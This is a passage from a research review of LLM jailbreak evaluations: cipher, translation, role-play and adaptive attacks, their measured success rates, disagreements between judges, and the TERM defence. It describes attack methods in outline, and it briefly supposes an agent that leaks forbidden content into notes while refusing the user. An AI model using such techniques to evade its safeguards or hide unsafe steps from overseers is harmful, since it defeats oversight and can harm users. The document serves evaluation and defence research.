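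One group of attacks used six fixed transformations: Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, adding examples, a popular role play, and framing the request as an encyclopaedia article. The test included these ciphers but not HackAgent's CipherChat attack. The other attacks were PAIR and TAP, which adapt to the target's replies, and a set of persuasion techniques that reword the request once. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

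| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The PAIR tests were incomplete and covered different topics for the two models, so that row is less reliable than the others.

Franco gives no separate rate for ciphers, and a low average could in principle hide a weakness to one transformation. His counts rule out a large one. Each of the six transformations ran on all 7,826 requests, and together they produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if every success had come from the character ciphers, their rates would have been

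80 / 7,826 = 1.0% and 17 / 7,826 = 0.2%

In 2023, by contrast, the full Base64 attack by Wei and colleagues had worked on 38% of requests to Claude v1.3.

Two explanations are more plausible than an inability to read the codes, since Anthropic's researchers had found in May 2026 that Opus 4.6 kept most of its ability under ciphers. First, Franco's transformations changed only the request and left out CipherChat's lesson in the code and its unsafe examples. Some ciphers had been much less effective without those examples, even on GPT-4. Second, the five judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, and the scorer could have missed a harmful reply in code.

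The adaptive attacks did better, though they still failed on more than nine requests in ten. Their successes usually came within the first or second round of rewriting, and the examples that Franco prints from Opus 4.8 all gave a plausible purpose for the request and used no encoding. The attacks succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, but the size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1. One of the framings he mentions, a novelist writing a violent scene, is closer to DeepInception than to any cipher.

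#### The SORRY-Bench audit

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran all 20 of SORRY-Bench's rewordings on 17 systems. Nine of these were separate models. The other eight were four sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with its reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the share of requests that some of the systems fulfilled, averaged over the four ciphers, the five translations and the five persuasion techniques:

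| System | Plain | Ciphers | Translations | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 1.8% | 41.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 58.6% | 0.9% | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 83.0% | 6.9% | 25.9% | 97.1% |

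Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3 8B have almost the same cipher score, but this doesn't mean they are equally safe. Qwen3 8B fulfilled more than half of the plain requests and nearly all of those that used persuasion. A model that compliant is unlikely to refuse a request just because it is in Morse code, so Qwen3 8B probably couldn't do the task.

Latif and colleagues warn about this. A low score under a cipher, they write, may mean that the model failed to decode the request or perform the task, and doesn't by itself establish a refusal. Their scoring method adds a further complication, because a program decodes every reply to a cipher request before the judge sees it, whether or not the reply is in code. Suppose a reader uses a Caesar cipher to ask a library chatbot for a novel's ending, which it must not reveal:

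| What the chatbot does | What the judge sees | Recorded as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to read the cipher and replies with gibberish | Gibberish | Not fulfilled |
| Reads the question and refuses | A refusal, or gibberish | Not fulfilled |
| Reads it and reveals the ending in cipher | The ending | Fulfilled |
| Reads it and reveals the ending in plain English | Gibberish | Not fulfilled |

In the last case, the program moves each letter of "the butler" back three places and passes "qeb yrqibo" to the judge. The benchmark therefore records that the chatbot did not give away the ending, even though it did. Models that reason before answering may be especially likely to reply in plain English instead of cipher. An audit could distinguish all four cases if it also kept the undecoded reply and recorded whether the model had recovered the question. Handa and colleagues had already checked whether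 models recovered the question in 2024.

With those reservations, the scores of the strongest models have fallen since the first SORRY-Bench tests. GPT-4o's rates in the four ciphers averaged about 25% in 2024, and GPT-5.5's averaged 4.7%. OpenAI may have improved its safety training, but the test conditions could explain part of the drop. Latif and colleagues limited GPT-5.5's output to 1,024 tokens, and OpenAI's models use some of those tokens for hidden reasoning. Even on the 440 plain requests, GPT-5.5 returned nothing 54 times and OpenAI's own filters blocked another 37. The researchers counted both as safe. Decoding Morse code takes more reasoning than reading English, so the limit may have cut off more of the encoded answers.

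#### What has been fixed for ciphers

Franco's results suggest that two Claude models are "patched" in the middle sense, with a fix for a whole family of attacks, at least for codes as familiar as Base64. Neither Franco nor Latif and colleagues report a separate result for the complete CipherChat prompt with its unsafe examples, so there is less evidence about the published attack than about the codes it used.

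These tests provide no evidence that models recognise a harmful request in every form they can understand. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, newer attacks that encode, mask or scramble a request still had an average success rate of 26.0% on GPT-5.1, although two attacks that interleave separate tasks account for much of that average.

### Translation: good protection in some models, little in others

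All three commercial models in the SORRY-Bench audit fulfilled fewer requests in translation than in plain English. Part of the drop may come from the small model that Latif and colleagues used to translate the answers back into English, since a garbled translation is likely to count as a failure. But under the same procedure, Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 41.3% of translated requests, compared with 33.6% in English, so the procedure could detect harmful answers. That small open model still showed the gap that Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues had found in 2023.

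An average over five languages can conceal a weakness in one of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, gives success rates for translated requests language by language. A selection of its results for open models shows enormous differences:

| Language | Qwen 27B | gpt-oss | Gemma 31B | Llama 70B | Olmo 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
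| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
| Bulgarian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 11.9% |

The model matters far more than the language. Bengali was ChatGPT's least safe language in both 2023 studies that tested it, but Qwen 27B is as safe in Bengali as in Arabic. Llama 70B still shows the old pattern, with a rate of unsafe responses four times as high in Bengali as in Arabic.

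Olmo 32B's rate in Amharic seems oddly low compared with its 25% in Bengali and Albanian. It may write Amharic too badly to give a usable answer. That would fit the pattern in the first SORRY-Bench results, where models seemed to become more vulnerable in a language as they learned it, then safer once their safety training caught up. Qwen 27B and gpt-oss appear to have reached that last stage in most of these languages. gpt-oss is still slightly more vulnerable in Amharic and Basque than in the others, but far less so than the 2023 models were.

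#### Longer conversations

Most of the tests above use a single message. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, held multi-turn conversations with commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 75.8% when people ran the attacks.

The increase depended heavily on the language:

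| Language | Increase with human attackers |
| --- | --- |
| Afrikaans | 20.0 points |
| isiZulu | 12.7 points |
| isiXhosa | 12.3 points |
| Kiswahili | 1 point |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether such attacks succeed. That may be right, but besides writing better Afrikaans, human attackers can notice which line of argument is working and press it, which would raise the success rate in any language. Separating the two effects would take a test in which human translators polish the automated prompts without changing their strategy.

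Whatever the cause, rates of 60% and more make it unlikely that commercial developers have closed the gap. They also can't be compared directly with the single-message rates of 2023, because a long conversation is itself a jailbreak technique.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports a contrary result. It tested attacks over several turns, in seven languages, on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Switching from English to another language did not consistently help the attacker. Urdu and Telugu had the least training text of the languages tested, yet Telugu was among the two most harmful settings for only one of the three models analysed, and Urdu for none. An agent has to use its tools correctly as well as agree to the request, so weak command of a language could hinder the attack even after the agent agrees.

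Attack success also varies between languages with plenty of training text. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish on four leading models that accept images as well as text. Success rates had fallen from one generation to the next in three of the four model families, but the ranking of the models changed with the language. The safest model on an English benchmark may therefore not be the safest for a company's customers in Mexico.

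Translation has no fixed prompt for a developer to block, so the narrowest sense of "patched" hardly applies to it. The middle sense is a fix for a whole family of attacks. For single requests in the languages in the table, the results for Qwen 27B and gpt-oss support calling translation patched in this sense, but those for Llama 70B and Olmo 32B do not. The deepest sense also requires the protection to hold in longer conversations and against other disguises in the same languages, and the results from South Africa are evidence against this for commercial chatbots.

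### How judges change the result

All of these rates depend on a judge, and recent comparisons suggest that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of target. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three judges on the same attacks and targets: one that only checks for stock refusal phrases, a classifier fine-tuned for the task, and a Qwen3 model that applies the criteria of StrongREJECT, a scoring method from Souly and colleagues (2024).

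| Attack and target | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInception, Llama 2 | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna | 78% | 0% | 32% |
| DeepInception, Qwen3 | 72% | 0% | 50% |
| Low-resource languages, Llama 2 | 92% | 50% | 2% |
| Low-resource languages, Vicuna | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| Low-resource languages, Qwen3 | 96% | 58% | 0% |

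The classifier and the Qwen3 judge rank DeepInception and translation in opposite order. The classifier's labels show DeepInception never working and translation usually working, while the Qwen3 judge's show DeepInception working fairly often and translation almost never. Correcting for a generally strict or lenient judge therefore cannot reconcile the results.

Keyword matching counts a harmless story as a success because it contains no apology, and it would do the same with a refusal in Zulu that nobody had translated into English. The disagreement between the other two judges is harder to explain. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* lists several possible reasons, including different definitions of success and different sensitivity to narrative or foreign-language answers, and notes that only independent labels for individual answers could show which judge was wrong.

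#### StrongREJECT and GuidedBench

StrongREJECT is meant to stop judges from rewarding empty answers. It scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is. If the library chatbot replied that the novel's ending is full of surprises, a keyword judge would find no refusal and count the reply as a success. StrongREJECT should score it low because it reveals nothing specific.

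GuidedBench, which Ruixuan Huang and colleagues published in 2025, instead has a language model judge each answer against guidelines written by hand for that harmful question. For the novel, a guideline might require the culprit's name and motive. This leaves different judges less room to apply their own ideas of what counts as an answer. The JailMeter team objects that such guidelines can be too restrictive for open-ended questions, which many different answers could satisfy.

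JailMeter cuts an answer down to the parts relevant to the original question, then decides whether those parts answer it completely. This should help with DeepInception, whose answers bury any useful content in dialogue between characters. To test JailMeter, the team collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no obvious refusal, had people label them, and compared several judges' verdicts with those labels.

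The comparison gives each judge's recall (the share of real successes that it finds) and precision (the share of its reported successes that are real). From these figures one can work out what attack success rate each judge would have reported on the same answers. If b is the share that people labelled as successes, then

reported rate = b × recall / precision

Here b is about 22%. For the judge from JailbreakRadar, a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, recall is 98.6% and precision 23.6%, so the reported rate would be 0.22 × 0.986 / 0.236, or about 92%. The same calculation for other judges gives very different answers:

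| Judge | Success rate it would report |
| --- | --- |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% |
| HarmBench's prompt for a language model | 34% |
| JailMeter | 22% |
| Human labels | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% |

A paper could therefore use the same answers to report an attack as a near-total success or a near-total failure. StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the successes that people had found. When the team replaced its judge model, GPT-4o mini, with the more capable GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT found no successes at all, perhaps because GPT-5.1 applied the strict criteria even more strictly.

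This comparison somewhat favours JailMeter. The human annotators counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic, which is the definition JailMeter was built to apply. A judge that gives credit for partial help would look inaccurate by this standard even if it worked as intended. Partial help can still be dangerous, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak.

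#### Which re-tests hold up

Even with a panel of judges, the measured success rate depends heavily on how many the experimenter requires to agree. In Franco's tests of TAP and persuasion on Opus 4.8, the rate was 10.4% when one of the five judges was enough, 5.8% when four were required, and 1.4% when all five were. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models at every threshold, but the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on the threshold.

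Latif and colleagues found a similar reversal between a commercial model and a small open one. On plain SORRY-Bench requests, the benchmark's judge gave rates of 17.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.1% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the small model looked safer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rates were 3.4% and 5.7%. SORRY-Bench's judge measures whether a model fulfilled a request, including requests that many developers allow, whereas the Haiku judge checked for unsafe help.

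DeepInception's 0% success rate on GPT-5.1 is more trustworthy because the same judge, GPT-4o, scored at least half of the DeepInception answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo as successes. A judge that couldn't detect harm inside a story would have given both models a zero.

The audit's cipher scores do not show whether its new decoder and judge can detect a successful attack. No system with a published cipher average scored above 6.9%, even those that complied with nearly everything else, so the audit has no example of the decoder and judge working together on a large number of successful answers. In 2024, SORRY-Bench recorded 46% for GPT-4o in a Caesar cipher, using its own decoder. Running GPT-4o through the new procedure would show whether the procedure can still detect a cipher attack that works.

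## What the citations count

Researchers can keep citing a jailbreak long after new models refuse it. DeepInception scored 0% on GPT-5.1, yet at least three teams ran it again in 2026. A high citation count could mean that a paper explained something lasting about safety training, or only that its attack is easy to rerun.

The citation counts are rough. In April 2026 an online catalogue of language-model security research listed 160 citations for the CipherChat paper by Yuan and colleagues but gave no source for the figure. Counts for the same paper also differ between databases, because Google Scholar includes preprints and theses that more selective indexes leave out. A fair comparison with DeepInception, XSafety or better-known work such as GCG and PAIR would need counts from one database on the same day.

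Interest in CipherChat's original code had nearly stopped by May 2026. That month, SourcePulse's *CipherChat*, a page that tracks the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, showed 628 stars (users' bookmarks). Only two had been added in the previous 30 days, compared with an average of about 19 a month since the paper appeared. But researchers can run the ciphers through EasyJailbreak or SORRY-Bench without visiting the original code, and some may cite only the suite.

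### Four uses of a citation

People who study citations distinguish references that a paper depends on from those that only acknowledge earlier work. A jailbreak paper can cite an attack as an item in a list, a baseline to beat, part of a test, or support for an explanation of why safety training fails, and only the last of these uses credits the cited paper with an insight.

In their September 2026 survey, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues found 271 candidate studies on attacks and sorted them into 116 distinct attacks. Anyone who summarises a field of that size in a paragraph needs one example of each kind of attack and will probably pick a familiar one. CipherChat is a convenient example of a cipher attack, so a new paper may cite it even if nothing in the paper depends on it.

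Nine works from 2025 and 2026 that use the papers in different ways can be sorted by their most substantial use:

| Use | Works | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item in a list | Goel and colleagues | 1 |
| Baseline to beat | None | 0 |
| Component of a test | Chen and colleagues; Banerjee and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; the JailMeter team; *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*; the defence paper *TERM* | 7 |
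| Support for an explanation | Maple and colleagues, version 1.0 | 1 |

This selection of nine is small and skewed toward studies that ran the attacks or used the datasets, so it doesn't show how common each use is among all citing papers. Passing mentions are almost certainly far more common than one in nine. The single explanatory use is also unusual, since Maple and colleagues cite CipherChat to explain why encoding attacks might fail, not why safety training does.

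None of the nine papers uses an earlier attack as a baseline, because none mainly proposes a new attack. In an earlier paper, on bijection learning (2024), Huang, Li and Tang did use baselines, comparing the encodings they invented with older ones that included CipherChat's codes.

### TERM, a defence tested on old attacks

The most recent of the nine papers is *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), from Nanjing University, its research institute in Shenzhen, and Microsoft. It cites Yuan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues twice in lists of attack types, and its seven tests include a cipher attack and a multilingual attack. Its nested attack is ReNeLLM, and it does not cite DeepInception or XSafety.

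TERM changes how a model computes its answer and requires no retraining. As a model writes, its attention heads spread their weight over earlier tokens. Dang and colleagues measure how evenly they do so:

H = −(1 / log K) Σ_i p_i log p_i

K is the number of earlier tokens considered, and p_i is the share of attention on token i. H is 0 if all attention is on one token and 1 if every token gets an equal share. H is 0.5 if attention is split equally between two of four tokens.

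The program measures H over the end of the prompt, then keeps measuring while the model answers. If attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt, a control value C rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then multiplies the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state by

ω = 1 − βC

where β sets the strength and ω can't fall below −1. A small C leaves the layer's contribution almost intact, while a large one shrinks or reverses it. In a test on one Llama model, this moved the internal states for harmful prompts closer to those associated with refusal, and moved the states for harmless prompts away from them.

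The table gives the share of attacks that five of the models blocked, first without TERM and then with it:

| Model | Cipher | Multilingual | ReNeLLM | Average of seven attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 99% | 22% → 97% | 37% → 97% | 38.1% → 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% → 97% | 14% → 99% | 3% → 98% | 41.4% → 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 100% | 1% → 90% | 27% → 89% | 30.3% → 89.3% |
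| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 72% → 75% | 95.0% → 95.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96% → 98% | 99% → 100% | 69% → 72% | 94.6% → 95.6% |

Dang and colleagues base their main comparison with other defences on the first three models. TERM did very well on them, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests with it than without it. Two of the seven tests, the cipher and multilingual attacks, accounted for between 42% and 46% of the average improvement.

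The cipher scores of zero mean that the attack succeeded on every request to three fairly small models. They need an explanation before anyone relies on them. In the SORRY-Bench audit, the related Qwen2.5 3B fulfilled only 2.5% of encoded requests, and in Dang and colleagues' own tests, Qwen3 0.6B blocked 95% of cipher attacks. A model that small probably can't read Morse code. Perhaps the cipher test differed between the two groups of models, or the judge treated unreadable replies differently. SelfCipher, which needs no decoding, could explain the high success rates on the first three models, but not why the others blocked so many more attacks.

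### The case that the counts reflect convenience

The 2023 attacks require very little work because they need no training or access to a model's weights, and their code is public. Li and colleagues advertise DeepInception as a "lightweight method" and contrast it with attacks that need heavy computation. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks in a shared library, DeepInception shrank from 536 lines of code to 101, and ReNeLLM from 2,081 to 390. GTA, one of the more elaborate attacks, still took 1,385 lines. On average, 82.5% of the code each module runs is shared by all the attacks.

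A researcher can add DeepInception to a comparison in an afternoon, which gives the results table another row and the DeepInception paper another citation. Reviewers may also expect to see the attacks that earlier papers used, in which case each comparison makes the next one more likely.

A new attack can also look better than it is when compared only with old ones, such as those from 2023. On GPT-5.1, a new attack that succeeded on 10% of requests would beat DeepInception by ten points. It would still be a poor attack, because the 30 that Fang and colleagues tested averaged 29.5% on that model.

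Defences have the opposite problem. Qwen3.5 9B blocked 94.6% of the seven attacks with no added defence, so a defence that did nothing would score 94.6% on it. Mia and colleagues argue for judging a defence by its "marginal security gain beyond native alignment", meaning what it adds to the model's own refusals. By that measure, TERM gained 58.9 points on Llama 3.1 8B and one point on Qwen3.5 9B. Dang and colleagues publish the undefended rates needed to calculate these gains. With only the final scores, the two results would look almost equally good.

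The choice of models matters as much as the choice of attacks. The three models in TERM's main comparison all date from 2024, and the old attacks still work on them. A defence therefore has plenty of room to improve the score, but the results are much less useful to a company using a 2026 model. Mia and colleagues ran their own experiments on an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a newer one, Qwen3.5 4B, and found that how much a defence helped depended heavily on the model and the attack.

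A fixed prompt can't adapt to a new defence either. An attacker who knew how TERM worked could look for wording that kept the model's attention concentrated. Dang and colleagues leave stronger threats, including adaptive and multi-turn attacks, to future work, so their high scores don't show how TERM would fare against someone trying to defeat it.

### The case for keeping old attacks

Because a fixed attack never changes, it is easy to beat but also useful for comparing models. DeepInception's fall to 0% on GPT-5.1 is informative because the template stayed the same. Adaptive attacks make comparisons less clean. For example, Franco's results for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from two different attacker models.

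TERM's results contain another good example. Dang and colleagues ran the same seven attacks on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These are the shares blocked without the defence:

| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual | 60% | 15% | 20% | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Cipher | 95% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 94% | 92% |

The multilingual block rate falls and then climbs with model size. The smallest model may have blocked 60% because it couldn't write a usable answer in the other languages, or because it refuses readily. It also turned down about 22% of harmless requests. From 1.7 billion parameters up, each larger model was safer. The first SORRY-Bench results followed a similar pattern, but the models here all come from one family.

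If the six models had similar safety training, the rise suggests that larger models are better at carrying refusals from one language to another. That would be evidence against Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone wouldn't help, at least for translation. The cipher row is much less useful, because it barely changes with size and doesn't distinguish refusals from failures to read the cipher.

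Fixed attacks can also catch regressions, in which a change that improves a model overall makes it worse in some cases. On Qwen3 14B, TERM raised the average share of blocked attacks from 72.7% to 79.1%, but the share fell from 97% to 91% for AutoDAN, from 98% to 94% for GCG and from 24% to 21% for ReNeLLM. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The average alone would have hidden the three drops in blocked attacks. They are small enough that chance could explain them, but they still give a developer a reason to rerun those attacks before using the defence.

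The old attacks are harder to defend as a test of whether safety training generalizes to unfamiliar inputs. Morse code and DeepInception's template were unfamiliar in 2023, but any developer can now train on them, so a low score today may show only that a developer did. The tests of GPT-4o by Handa and colleagues suggest a better use, with a familiar code such as Base64 as a control for a new one. An old attack can still help test how far refusals extend, but only when paired with a new variant.

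Even a good pair of attacks would miss some failures in AI agents, which plan and keep notes over many steps. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's final answer could be safe while its earlier steps were not. Suppose an agent must not disclose how a novel ends. It might write the ending into notes that another program can read, then refuse to tell the user. A judge given only the reply would record a refusal. The 2023 papers tested replies, so rerunning their tests unchanged would not show what the agent wrote in its notes.

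### Who explained the failure?

Wei and colleagues deserve most of the credit for explaining why the three techniques work, because they described mismatched generalisation before any of them appeared. Yuan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues each apply that general explanation to one kind of input. In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues attribute CipherChat's success to safety techniques being "mainly conducted in natural languages". Deng and colleagues make the same point about protective measures that had "primarily focused on English".

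Yuan and colleagues contributed readability tests and controls, and Deng and colleagues drew attention to people who get past the safety training by accident. Such accidents matter even if nobody is attacking the model, and they are easy to overlook in a theory of jailbreaks.

DeepInception has the weakest claim, because competing objectives, which also comes from Wei and colleagues, fits its results better than the Milgram analogy does.

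Jiao, one of CipherChat's authors, describes the paper on his website as a study of whether safety training generalises to ciphers. The catalogue that lists its 160 citations tags it "cipher", "encoding" and "bypass", and Dang and colleagues cite it as a type of attack. The introduction to *TERM* likewise cites Wei and colleagues as evidence that models remain vulnerable, without mentioning their two explanations. So a paper can cite a source without crediting its explanation.

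An idea can also spread without a citation to its source. Jiang and colleagues, writing in June 2026 about detecting multilingual jailbreaks, say that safety training has not kept pace with models' ability in other languages. Their point is very close to the one Wei and colleagues made in 2023 when they called for safety-capability parity.

For languages, at least, the explanation seems to have changed what developers do more than what researchers study. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, with even widely spoken languages such as Chinese receiving little attention by comparison. Zheng Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, who both worked on the survey, had also written the 2023 paper on attacking GPT-4 in Zulu and other languages. A comment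 announcing the survey describes multilingual safety training and evaluation as "now standard practice", then raises the question of whether the problem is solved.
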